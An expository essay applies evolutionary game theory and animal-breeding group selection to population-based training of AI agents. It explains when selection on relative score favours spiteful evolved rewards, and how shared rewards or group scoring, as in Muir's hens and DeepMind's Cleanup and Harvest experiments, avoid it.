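Evolutionary game theory usually tests a strategy by imagining a population of residents who all play it, then adding a mutant that plays something else. The strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants do worse than the residents. The original test assumes an infinite population, in which hurting an opponent gives a mutant no advantage because the few residents it meets do not affect the residents' average.

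Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the test for evolutionary stability to finite populations and to games with any number of players. In a finite population, players using a stable strategy act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. The tendency to harm competitors is stronger in smaller populations.

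Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, sets out the condition in a form that is easy to apply to a population of agents. Suppose N agents play the same game in random groups of n, and exactly one of them is a mutant. There are three payoffs to keep track of:

- M is the mutant's payoff.
- C is the average payoff of the n − 1 residents in the mutant's group.
- R is the payoff of the N − n residents in the other groups.

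The mutant spreads if it does better than the average resident:

M > [(n − 1)C + (N − n)R] / (N − 1).

Moving the co-players' payoff to the left gives

M − wC > (1 − w)R, where w = (n − 1)/(N − 1).

If the mutant played like everyone else, M, C and R would all be equal, and so would the two sides. The mutant therefore spreads if its behaviour raises M − wC above the residents' level. It can earn more or make its co-players earn less, and the spite weight w sets how much the co-players' losses count.

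| Population | Spite weight w | Value of taking 1 point from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, one pair | 1 | 1 |
| 8 agents in pairs, as in the Doom duels | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 30 agents in fours, as in Capture the Flag | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 32 agents in fours, as in soccer | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 agents in fours | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The last column is 1/(N − 1), because a point taken from one agent lowers the average of the N − 1 others by that amount. A behaviour that costs c and takes a total of H from other agents therefore spreads if

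c < H/(N − 1).

For example, suppose one of 30 agents gives up 1 point per game to make each of its three co-players lose 10. The total loss of 30 points lowers the average score of the other 29 agents by 30/29, which is more than the 1 point the agent gives up, so the behaviour spreads. If each co-player lost only 9 points, the average would fall by 27/29, and the behaviour would die out.

In this example, harmful behaviour keeps spreading once it starts to spread. An agent never plays against itself, so each harmful agent has one fewer harmful agent among its possible co-players than a harmless agent does. That advantage is the same whether there are two harmful agents or 29. When all 30 are harmful, each loses 1 point per game by harming others and 30 from being harmed by its co-players, so selection on standing has made every agent 31 points worse off.

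### How small the population has to be

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reviews a model by Huck and Oechssler in which one player proposes how to split 2 units of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Each individual plays once in each role, and nobody knows in advance who will refuse. Suppose everyone offers a small amount δ and keeps 2 − δ. A mutant that refuses such offers loses δ and makes the proposer lose 2 − δ. By the condition above, refusing spreads if δ is less than 2/N. This threshold is 0.25 with eight individuals and 0.067 with 30.

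Larger populations limit harm that lowers the harmer's own payoff, but they do not remove the effect when harming others leaves that payoff unchanged. *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (Neill, 2004) gives an example in which residents earn 2 against each other and 0 against a mutant, while a mutant earns 2 against residents and −1 against another mutant. A single mutant always earns 2, while the residents average slightly less because they sometimes meet it. The mutant therefore does better in any finite population. Its advantage disappears when there are three mutants, because they hurt each other too, but a few such agents can survive in a population of any size.

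Schaffer's own example, which Neill describes, was the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a resource, and each can fight for it (hawk) or avoid a fight (dove). In a version from Alger and Weibull's survey, a hawk gets 4 against a dove, which gets 0. Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get −1 each. Applying the spite weight to these payoffs gives the following stable mixtures:

| Population, playing in pairs | Chance of playing hawk | Average payoff |
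|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 67% | 0.67 |
| 30 | 71% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 89% | −0.37 |
| 6 | 100% | −1.00 |

With 30 animals, the extra fighting is modest but still lowers their average payoff by nearly a third. With eight, the average animal would be better off if nobody played.

Ireland found a similar pattern in contests where the highest bidder wins a prize and everybody pays their bid. The contestants in each contest together spend N/(N − 1) times the value of the prize, where N is the size of the whole population. That is twice the prize's value in a population of two, but only about 3% more than its value in a population of 30, however many of them compete in each contest.

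### Where population-based training departs from the model

A PBT population rarely consists of a single mutant among identical residents. The Capture the Flag run began with 30 different reward tables, and several could change in the same period. This variation matters little if a behaviour lowers the actor's payoff and others' payoffs by fixed amounts, because the condition for selection to favour it is the same however common it is. The variation matters more when a reward table's payoff depends on which other tables are present.

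The model also assumes random groups. The soccer run satisfied this assumption, but Capture the Flag matched agents by skill, which has two opposite effects. First, similar agents share more games, so an agent can do more damage to a close rival. Suppose two agents share a fraction q of their games, and one gives up c of its own score per game to lower every co-player's score by h. It gains on the other if c is less than qh. Random groups of four from a population of 30 give q = 0.10. If matchmaking raises q to 0.30, the limit on c triples.

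On the other hand, matchmaking also puts relatives together, because a fresh copy has the same skill as its parent, and agents with a harmful reward then harm each other. Under random matching, a harmful agent's co-player is less likely to be harmful than a harmless agent's co-player, by 1/29 or 3.4 percentage points. Harmful behaviour that also sets the agent itself back by a fixed amount can raise it above the population average only because of this gap, so it cannot do so if matchmaking closes the gap. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely skill follows descent, which in turn depends on how much the population's lineages differ in strength.

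Noise weakens selection for mild spite. The agent that gave up 1 point to take 10 from each co-player gained only 0.03 points per game on the average of the others. If scores vary by 10 points from game to game, the difference between two agents' averages over 1,000 games still has a standard error of about 0.45, so luck would hide the advantage.

Copying thresholds have a similar effect, because mild spite may never give an agent a large enough lead to be copied. Schaffer's condition also gives equal weight to harm to any resident, but under truncation selection, as with the ten ranked agents, harming another agent helps only if it changes who falls below the cutoff.

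The spite weight also depends on which agents the system compares. Ireland points out that N should include only the players whose results count in the comparison, even if the whole population is much larger. If a designer divides 32 agents playing in pairs into four separate populations of eight, the weight rises from 1/31 to 1/7.

### Why Capture the Flag cannot separate winning from harming

In a zero-sum game, the co-players' payoffs add up to −M, so their average C is −M/(n − 1). Putting this into Schaffer's condition gives

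M − wC = M + M/(N − 1) = M × N/(N − 1).

When payoffs sum to zero, the spite term only multiplies the agent's own payoff by a constant, which is 30/29 for a population of 30, so the order of strategies stays the same. If the payoffs sum to some other fixed total, the term also subtracts a constant, which doesn't change the order either.

Capture the Flag is of this second kind if fitness is the chance of winning and a draw counts as half a win. The four players' chances always add up to 2, since teammates share a result and the two teams' chances add up to 1. Selection for winning and selection for doing better than others therefore favour the same behaviour. The growth of the reward for tagging fits both equally well, and no further analysis of these matches could show which one caused it. Telling them apart would require a game in which an agent can harm another without improving its own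 result.

Whether the equivalence holds depends on how the designer scores fitness. In the Doom duels, a tie counted the same as a defeat, so an agent that turned a defeat into a tie gained nothing itself but denied its opponent a win. With eight agents in pairs, this lowers the average score of the other seven by one seventh of a win. Relative selection therefore restores a small part of the incentive to defend that the scoring removed.

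Costs also break the equivalence. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, apply Schaffer's condition to a population made up of two rival teams. Every member chooses how much effort to spend, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each member of the winning team receives a prize Q. The stable effort per member in teams of n is

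x = Q / (2(2n − 1)).

In teams of two, selection on standing leads each player to spend Q/6, while players who care only about their own payoff would each spend Q/8. Each team still wins half the time, but the extra spending lowers the expected payoff per player from 0.375Q to 0.333Q. In Capture the Flag, effort did not reduce fitness, so extra effort could not be wasteful in this way.

Konrad and Morath also found that many different combinations of concern for teammates and spite towards opponents produce the stable effort. More of one can make up for less of the other, even though no player can see another's preferences. Similarly, an evolved table with a large reward for a teammate's captures might lead to much the same play as one with a large penalty for the opponents' captures. If so, we could not judge how hostile an agent is from the penalty alone.

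### What changes when preferences evolve

Schaffer's mutants inherit a way of playing, whereas PBT agents inherit a reward table and a network and then adjust their play to their surroundings. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a model closer to PBT, known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In this model, individuals choose actions to satisfy their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoff, such as food or money. Preferences correspond to the internal reward, and material payoff corresponds to fitness.

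Much of this work asks whether selfishness, meaning a preference for only one's own material payoff, can survive. Alger and Weibull's survey shows that the answer depends largely on whether others can see an individual's preferences. In a large population with random matching, selfishness is stable if preferences are hidden, because a player with any other preference sometimes chooses an action that earns it less and gets nothing in return. If preferences are visible, others may respond to them, so a preference can spread because of its effect on opponents' actions, even though selection acts on absolute payoff.

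The clearest example is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each decide how much to produce. Let the firms produce x and y, with no costs, and let the price be a − x − y. The first firm's profit is

π = x(a − x − y).

If both firms care only about profit, each produces a/3 and earns 0.111a². These outputs are a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing only its own output.

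Now let the first firm maximise its own profit plus α times its rival's. Its best output is

x = (a − (1 + α)y)/2.

A negative α is a spiteful preference, and it makes the firm produce more at any given output of its rival. A rival that knows this produces less. Suppose the only possible weights are 0 and −1/3, and each firm knows the other's weight. The first firm's profit is then:

| First firm's weight | Against a selfish rival | Against a rival with weight −1/3 |
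|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| −1/3 (spiteful) | 0.120 | 0.094 |

A spiteful firm earns more against either type of rival, so spite spreads. But when every firm is spiteful, each earns 0.094 instead of the original 0.111.

The weight of −1/3 is the one that leads the firm to its most profitable output. If the firm raises its output by one unit, a rival with the same preference cuts its own by (1 + α)/2, which raises the price by the same amount and earns the firm x(1 + α)/2. A spiteful preference adds −αy to the value the firm places on producing another unit. The firm's output is most profitable when these two amounts are equal. With x = y, this gives −α = (1 + α)/2, so α = −1/3.

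Published results give the same value. In 1998 Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied the payoff (b − x)x + cxy, which is the duopoly when b = a and c = −1, but they allowed only selfish and altruistic preferences. In 2000 Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out that spite could be stable when c is negative. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is c/(2 − c), or −1/3 for the duopoly. (Alger and Weibull's survey gives c/2 at one point, but its other formula puts a weight of 1 − c/2 on a player's own payoff and c/2 on the other's, which leads to c/(2 − c).) Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, also found that only selfish preferences are stable when players cannot see each other's preferences.

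Relative selection can produce spite whether or not preferences are visible, and the two causes reinforce each other. The next table shows both in the same duopoly, where firms play in random pairs.

| What selection compares | Can rivals see preferences? | Stable weight on rival's profit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute profit, very large population | No | 0 | 0.111 |
| Standing among 30 firms | No | −0.03 | 0.110 |
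| Standing among 8 firms | No | −0.14 | 0.105 |
| Absolute profit, very large population | Yes | −0.33 | 0.094 |
| Standing among 8 firms | Yes | −0.42 | 0.087 |
| Standing between 2 firms | Either | −1 | 0 |

When the population consists of two firms, each cares as much about lowering its rival's profit as about raising its own. They produce a/2 each, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In Ireland's general result, the price also equals the cost of production when all the firms compete in one market, and approaches the ordinary Cournot price when there are many separate markets.

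With eight or 30 firms, visible preferences are a stronger source of spite than relative selection. If agents can react to each other's rewards, a designer therefore can't rely on absolute scores alone to avoid harmful rewards.

The loss depends on which preferences can evolve. Ireland considers owners who pay managers a bonus for each unit sold as well as for profit. In a duopoly without costs, selection on absolute profit leads to a profit of 0.080 per firm with these bonuses, compared with 0.094 when firms instead evolve a weight on their rival's profit. Profit is lower with bonuses because aggression is more profitable against a rival that cuts its output more in response. A firm with a sales bonus cuts its output by half a unit when its rival produces one more, whereas a firm with a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit cuts it by a third of a unit. If selection is on standing among eight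 firms, profit under the bonus scheme falls further, to 0.069.

### Why selfishness is fragile when preferences are visible

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that, as in the duopoly, selfishness is unstable in almost all two-player games, and for almost any type of preference, if preferences are visible. When a selfish player is taking its best action, a very small change in that action barely lowers its payoff, but the other player's reaction can raise it by more.

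In the duopoly, for instance, a firm might put a weight of −0.1 on the profit of a selfish rival. This lowers the firm's own profit from 0.1111 to 0.1108 if the rival does not react, but raises it to 0.1145 if the rival does, so the gain is about ten times the possible loss.

A player committed to fighting can exploit selfish opponents in the hawk-dove game too. When a selfish player knows that its opponent will always play hawk, its best reply is dove, which gives the hawk 4. Selfish players earn only 0.67 against each other, so hawks invade. They don't take over because they do badly against other hawks. With the payoffs used earlier, the two types earn the same average, 0.15, when 10 of every 13 individuals are hawks.

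Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more hopeful result in 2007 for games with a finite number of actions. If preferences are visible and evolution can produce any preference, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff that two players using the same strategy can achieve. Otherwise, mutants can enter the population by treating residents as residents do and cooperating with each other.

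The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish residents always defect and earn 1. Mutants that recognise each other can cooperate among themselves and defect against residents. They earn 2 against each other and 1 against residents, so they do better on average than the residents. Escaping mutual harm in this way requires preferences that can distinguish one kind of opponent from another. The Capture the Flag reward table couldn't do this, because its penalty for an opponent's capture was the same for every opponent.

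### When concern for others is stable

The duopoly favours spite because one firm's higher output makes the other produce less. In a joint project, by contrast, one person's effort may make another's more worthwhile, in which case economists call their actions strategic complements. Bester and Güth's payoff has this property when c is positive. With c = 1/2, the formula gives a stable weight of +1/3, so each player cares about the other's payoff. In units of b², each then earns 0.469, compared with 0.444 if both are selfish and 0.500 if they cooperate fully. Alger and Weibull suggest that hunting large animals together would favour more altruism than gathering scarce food, where one person's effort leaves less for others to find.

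Concern for others can also evolve through recognition. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated agents that each maximised

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × opponent's payoff,

where δ could evolve between 0 and 1. Each agent knew its opponent's δ, and reproduction depended on the actual payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator paid 5, cooperation evolved once mutual cooperation paid more than 4.

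Conditional cooperators made this possible. They cared enough about others to cooperate with a cooperator, but not enough to let a defector exploit them. For example, if each agent gets 4.5 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from being exploited, conditional cooperators have δ between 0.1 and 0.2. They defected against selfish agents, who fell behind. But Salahshour and Couzin did not allow δ to be negative, so their simulations did not test whether concern for others would also have beaten spite. Bester and Güth's first analysis had the same limitation.

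When preferences are hidden, concern for others can still be stable if like meets like. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this by how much more likely an individual is to meet its own type than a member of the other type is. They call the difference, σ, the index of assortativity when one type is rare. It is zero under random matching in a very large population and one half for siblings. The stable preference is to maximise

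(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against an opponent that plays y. The second part is the payoff the player would get if its opponent did the same thing. Alger and Weibull describe it as a moral concern, because the player considers what would happen if others acted as it does.

In the Cournot duopoly, this preference leads to the same output as putting a weight of σ on the rival's profit. With σ = 1/2, each firm produces 0.286a and earns 0.122, which is more than the 0.111 each earns when both are selfish and close to the 0.125 each could earn if the two acted as a monopoly.

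The same measure explains Schaffer's spite. A single mutant among N individuals cannot meet itself, so its chance of meeting a mutant is zero, while a resident's chance is 1/(N − 1). The difference is −1/(N − 1), the negative of the spite weight for pairs. The same rule therefore produces both spite in small populations and concern among relatives. In a PBT run, the measure can be positive or negative, depending on how often matchmaking brings related agents together.

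These results suggest that if preferences are hidden and matching is random, selection in a small population should favour a slight penalty for other players' successes. If related agents often meet, it should favour a reward for those successes. When agents can also react to each other's preferences, the outcome depends on whether one agent's effort encourages or discourages the others' effort.

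### Do co-players that learn count as seeing preferences?

PBT agents can't see each other's reward tables, but they can react to them indirectly, because rewards change how an agent plays and the other agents learn from playing against it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied whether this indirect influence is enough to make a distorted goal worthwhile. In their model, people give goals to learning programs that play a game against each other repeatedly. The programs see only each other's actions. In the long run, each does almost as well as if it had played the best single action throughout.

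In a Cournot duopoly with a demand intercept of 1, each firm had a true production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both owners told their programs the truth, each firm earned 1/36. If one owner instead claimed a cost of 3/8, that owner's program produced more, the other program learned to produce less, and the first owner's profit rose to 1/32. But the other owner had the same incentive. In equilibrium, both owners claimed a cost of 2/5 and each firm earned only 1/50.

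Dividing profit by the square of the gap between the demand intercept and the true cost makes it comparable with the earlier examples. On this scale, profit falls from 0.111 to 0.080, the same as under visible sales bonuses. Learning from play alone therefore produced the full effect, although neither program ever observed the other's goal.

Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which false goals led both players to a better result. In another group of two-player games, which resemble matching pennies and include some zero-sum games, each owner could gain by being the only one to misreport their goals. When both misreported in equilibrium, their payoffs were the same as with honest goals, although the distorted rewards could change how their agents played.

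Kolumbus and Nisan's programs play the same opponent repeatedly, whereas a PBT agent usually learns from games against many others. Suppose 30 agents play the duopoly in random pairs and cannot tell their opponents apart. If one agent raises its output by 0.1, the average output its rivals face rises by only 0.1/29, or about 0.003. They cut their own output by half of that, rather than by the 0.05 they would choose if they knew whom they were facing. They make the same cut against every opponent, so the other agents benefit too. An agent's preference is therefore almost hidden from its rivals, even though they are all learning.

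Memory can make an opponent's preferences visible again. An agent that remembers the first minute of a match may recognise an aggressive opponent and avoid it for the rest of the game. The Capture the Flag agents had a two-speed memory, so they could in principle have reacted this way. Their reactions would then be specific to each opponent, as in the models with visible preferences.

The length of the burn-in also matters, because rivals need time to learn. If a firm adopts a weight of −1/3 while its selfish rival still produces a/3, the firm's profit first falls from 0.111 to 0.108, and rises to 0.120 only after the rival adjusts. Selection on absolute profit would reject the new preference if the comparison came too early. A direct comparison between the two firms would favour it immediately, because the rival's profit has already dropped to 0.093.

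A designer can test how visible an agent's rewards are to its co-players by training two versions of the agent under different reward tables and having both play the same co-players. If the co-players treat both versions the same way, the theoretical results for hidden preferences fit better, and the pressure towards spite comes mainly from population size and matchmaking. If the co-players give way to the more aggressive version, rewards for harming others can spread even when fitness is an absolute score.

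## Selecting individuals or groups: caged hens and social dilemmas

In Capture the Flag, one team's gain was always the other's loss, but in many other contests every competitor would do better if none harmed the others. Laying hens are a well-studied case. Farmers keep several in a cage, where an aggressive hen can take most of the food or even kill its cage-mates. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be picking aggressive ones, whose daughters will share cages with each other.

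### Direct and social effects

Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, extended the theory of breeding to cover such cases. An animal's genes have a direct effect, D, on its own performance and a social effect, S, on the performance of each companion. In a group of n animals, an animal's performance is the population average, plus its own D, plus the S of each of its n − 1 companions, plus chance. Its own S affects only its companions' performance.

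Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007), in *Multilevel selection 1*, developed this into a general theory of selection on individuals and groups. Its central quantity is the total breeding value, which counts everything an animal's genes do to the group:

T = D + (n − 1)S.

The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* gives an example with four unrelated animals, a population average of 20 and no chance effects.

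| Animal | Direct effect D | Social effect S on each companion | Performance | Total T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 33 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 26 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Breeding from the two best performers, animals 1 and 2, gives offspring that average 19.5, which is worse than the previous generation. Breeding from the two worst gives an average of 20.5. The best choice is animals 2 and 4, whose offspring average 21.5. Animal 1 performs so well partly because it never has to live with an animal like itself, but its offspring will.

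### When breeding from the best lowers the average

If group members are unrelated and the breeder selects individuals on their own performance, the expected change in the average is

R = (k/σ) × [var(D) + (n − 1)cov(D, S)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of performance, and k is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average. The variance of D measures how much animals differ in their direct effects. The covariance is negative if animals with good direct effects tend to have bad social effects. Without social effects, the formula reduces to the rule for dairy cows, in which offspring inherit a fixed share of their parents' advantage.

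An animal's performance is evidence of its social effect only through this covariance. If its companions are unrelated to it, their effects on its performance are due to chance, and its offspring do not inherit them.

In a cage of nine hens with a direct variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.2, the bracket is 1 + 8 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so choosing the best hens lowers average egg production. If σ is 2 and the breeder keeps roughly the top fifth, k is 1.4. The average direct effect then rises by 0.70, and the average social effect falls by 0.14. The next generation would lay more eggs if each hen lived alone, but each hen's eight companions together lower its output by 8 × 0.14 = 1.12, so the net change is 0.70 − 1.12 = −0.42.

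With the same variance and covariance, the bracket is +0.4 in a cage of four, zero in a cage of six and negative in larger cages. This assumes that the harm a hen does to each companion doesn't depend on how many hens share the cage. A hen that eats more than its share takes a fixed amount of food from the others, so each of them loses less when there are more of them. But a tall tree can shade several neighbours as badly as it would shade one. In games, an agent can do either kind of harm, by taking from a common pool or by obstructing everyone around it.

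Estimates for real animals include cases where selecting individuals should worsen the trait being selected. For the six-week weight of Japanese quail in cages of 16, William Muir estimated a direct variance of 33.7 and a covariance of −5.5. With 15 cage-mates, this gives 33.7 − 15 × 5.5 = −48.8. But competition does not always reverse the response. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a 2014 review, calculated that among laying hens that peck each other to death, selecting purebred hens on their own survival was still expected to lengthen the average survival time, even with unrelated cage-mates.

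*Associative Effects* also describes a 1963 barley experiment in which the varieties that yielded most in mixed plots yielded less when grown alone, while those that did badly in mixed plots had the highest yields alone. A PBT population similarly goes from mixed to uniform as one lineage spreads, so a reward table that wins against a variety of others may do badly once every co-player has it too.

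### Why selecting whole groups avoids the reversal

Suppose the breeder scores each cage by its total output and keeps or rejects all its hens together. Anything one hen does to another is now part of the score. The cage's total is n times the population average, plus the sum of its members' T values, plus chance. Choosing good cages therefore means choosing hens with high T on average, and the response is proportional to the variance of T:

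var(T) = var(D) + 2(n − 1)cov(D, S) + (n − 1)²var(S).

A variance cannot be negative, so the expected response cannot be negative either. If the variance of S in the cage of nine is 0.05, the variance of T is 1 − 3.2 + 3.2 = 1.0, whereas selecting individuals gives −0.6. Luck can still lead a breeder to choose a bad cage, but on average the choice goes in the right direction.

Group selection is slow when social effects are weak, because a good animal is averaged with ordinary ones. If there are no social effects and the members of each group are unrelated, selecting groups of two produces 71% of the response that selecting individuals would at the same intensity. For groups of n the fraction is 1/√n, so it falls to a third for groups of nine.

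The guarantee also holds only if the animals stay in groups of the same size. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that if breeders select in groups of one size and measure the result in groups of another, either individual or group selection can cause a decline. With the numbers above, selecting the best pairs of hens improves pairs, because the variance of D + S is 0.65. In cages of nine, the response depends on the covariance between D + S and D + 8S, which is 1 − 1.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the same selection makes those cages worse. Similarly, agents selected on their scores in pairs may not cooperate in larger groups.

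### Housing relatives together

A breeder can get some of the benefit of group selection without scoring groups. If cage-mates are related, a bully's companions tend to be bullies as well, and its own performance suffers. With relatedness r between cage-mates, the bracket in the formula for individual selection becomes

r × var(T) + (1 − r) × [var(D) + (n − 1)cov(D, S)].

It is a weighted average of the results for selecting groups and for selecting individuals. Alger and Weibull's stable preference is also a weighted average. The more often similar individuals meet, the more weight it puts on what happens when everyone behaves alike.

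| Cage-mates in the example of nine hens | Relatedness r | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | −0.6 |
| Half-sisters | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Full sisters | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Genetically identical | 1 | +1.0 |

For the quail, the chapter calculates that filling each cage of 16 with two families of half-siblings would change the bracket from −48.8 to +21.6. The breeder would still select individuals by their own weight.

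Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, tested how relatedness affects selection in live birds. They selected for survival and weight at 43 days, using a method that combined individual and group performance, and housed the birds either with relatives or in random groups. Mortality was 6.6% among birds housed with relatives and 8.5% among those in random groups. The response in weight was ten times as large among birds housed with relatives.

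### Muir's caged hens

The best-known experiment on selecting groups began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorn hens. Muir (1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*) housed each sire family, the daughters of one cock, together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's performance. For comparison, Muir maintained an unselected line of about the same breeding size in one-bird cages.

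| Annual figures for the selected line | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality (generations 2 and 6) | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The number of eggs per hen rose by a factor of 2.6. Survival doubled and the daily rate of laying rose by about 30%, so most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation.

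In the sixth generation, 8.8% of the selected hens in shared cages died, about the same as the 9.1% of unselected hens kept alone. Farmers trim hens' beaks to limit the damage they do to each other, and Muir concluded that group selection might have made this unnecessary.

The control line does not show what would have happened to unselected hens in shared cages over the same years, so better feed or care could explain part of the improvement. However, the control line's 9.1% mortality suggests that few hens die without harmful cage-mates. The cages also held sisters and half-sisters, so the experiment shows that group scoring combined with relatedness worked, but not how much each contributed. Muir also did not select a line hen by hen in the same cages, which would have tested whether individual selection raises mortality.

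### Checking a population of agents for the same problem

Copying agents by their own score in a game where they can affect each other is individual selection with social effects. The number of players in a game corresponds to the number of hens in a cage. A copy starts with its parent's whole network, so it inherits almost all of any stable advantage the parent had.

In a zero-sum game, an agent's co-players together lose whatever it gains through its direct effect, so every agent's T is zero. No method of selection can then raise the average score, which is why the average win rate in Capture the Flag stays at 50%. Bullying can lower the average only in games where T varies between agents.

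A designer can estimate the bracket from match records before deciding how to score agents. If the system draws players at random, an agent's average score over many games measures its direct effect, and its co-players' average score measures its social effect. Suppose that in a five-player game, the direct effects have a variance of 100 and their covariance with the social effects is −30. The bracket is 100 + 4 × (−30) = −20, so copying the top scorers should lower the population's average. The estimate needs many games per agent, because luck inflates the measured variance of the direct effects and can make copying by own score look safer than it is. The estimate also holds only for the current mix of agents.

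A hen that drives others from the food benefits from doing so, and its companions' losses are a side effect. This harm is selfish rather than spiteful, though both kinds can occur in the same population.

### Two games in which everyone can lose

Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested these ideas directly on evolved rewards in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). They used two games in which five agents move around a grid and collect apples for one point each. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone is selfish.

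In Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents remove waste from a nearby body of water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that cleans is away from the apples while others eat them. In Harvest, an apple grows back faster when there are more apples around it, and a patch never recovers once the agents have stripped it bare. An agent that leaves some apples for later risks losing them to another agent.

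Agents could also tag each other in both games. The tagger lost 1 point and the tagged player lost 50, so agents could use tagging to punish selfish players. A game lasted 1,000 steps, and each agent saw only the 15 × 15 squares around itself.

The population consisted of 50 agents, and 500 games of five players ran in parallel. Wang and colleagues used the same training system as for Capture the Flag but gave the agents a different kind of evolvable reward. An agent learned from its points plus an internal bonus, which came from a very small neural network:

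u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

The input f is a list of five numbers, one for each player's recent points, with the agent's own first. The influence of past points halves about every 27 steps. Each w is a list of five weights, so a reward network has 14 evolvable numbers in all, about as many as the 13 event weights in Capture the Flag.

Unlike those event weights, these numbers could change sign, because an explore step added or subtracted 0.1 instead of multiplying them. Evolution could therefore make another player's success count as either good or bad.

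An agent's fitness was a moving average of its points per game, including points lost by tagging or being tagged. Each new game counted for a thousandth of the average. The burn-in lasted 4 million steps, or 4,000 games, and by its end only about 2% of the average came from games played before it began.

### Three ways to organise selection

In the simplest version, each agent had its own reward network, played with agents drawn at random, and was copied based on its own points. This is like picking the best hens from cages of unrelated birds.

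A second version used assortative matching, which puts similar agents together. The system ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and filled each game with agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, an agent counted as more cooperative the further its points fell below the players' average. (That is a crude measure, because an agent that has just lost 50 points to a tag also looks cooperative.)

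In the third version, all five players in a game used the same reward network. Reward networks formed a separate population from the policies, the networks that chose actions. For each game, the system drew one reward network and five policies. A policy's fitness was still its own points, but a reward network's fitness was the total points of all five players.

| Matching | Reward network | What selects the reward | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
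|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 points per group | About 400 points per group |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own points | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | – | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | The agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by all five players | The group's points | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

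A group in Harvest gets a total of 400 if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. Agents in the two successful versions left apples to regrow. These versions matched an earlier method in which researchers hand-designed a reward that made agents dislike inequality.

Assortative matching had no effect without a reward network, probably because an agent learning only from its points has no incentive to clean during a game. Being matched with other cleaners in the next game is a benefit that comes too late for it to learn from, since it discounts rewards by 1% per step and a game lasts 1,000 steps. A reward network can make cleaning rewarding immediately. Agents with such a network then play with other cleaners, collect more apples and are more likely to be copied.

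Sharing a reward network has a similar effect to housing identical animals together. Suppose a network leads agents to take apples from each other. In the first version, the agent that takes the most may be copied despite the harm to the others. When all five players use the same network, the taker's gain and the victims' losses count toward the same score. Rival reward networks are also used in separate games, so a network can't improve its rank by lowering its rivals' scores. In Schaffer's condition, this corresponds to groups of one, for which the spite weight is zero.

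The usual drawback of group scoring is small here, because a shared reward network affects all five players in every game it is in, whereas a good hen in an ordinary cage contributes only a ninth of the result. Averaging over five policies also makes the network's score depend less on which policies were playing.

Separate populations also reduce hitchhiking, because each reward network worked with many different policies and had to be useful to most of them.

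In this third version, the players shared a reward network, the network was selected by the group's points, and rewards and policies evolved separately. Because these changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Two more runs would help separate their effects. One would keep a separate reward network for each agent but select the networks by the group's points. The other would use a shared network but select it by the points of one randomly chosen player. By the breeding formula, the second run should also succeed, because one player's score is a fair sample of how the network affects everyone who uses it.

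The number of repeated runs also limits the results. The shaded bands on Wang and colleagues' charts show variation among the agents within a population. Many of those agents are copies of each other, so the bands are weak evidence of how a new population would turn out.

### What the successful rewards looked like

The reward networks usually measured other players' success by the points each had recently earned. Another version used each agent's own estimate of the points it would earn in future. This version beat plain PBT when the players shared a network, but it was less stable than the usual one and generally did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the estimates were useless until the agents had learned to make good ones, while recent points were informative from the start.

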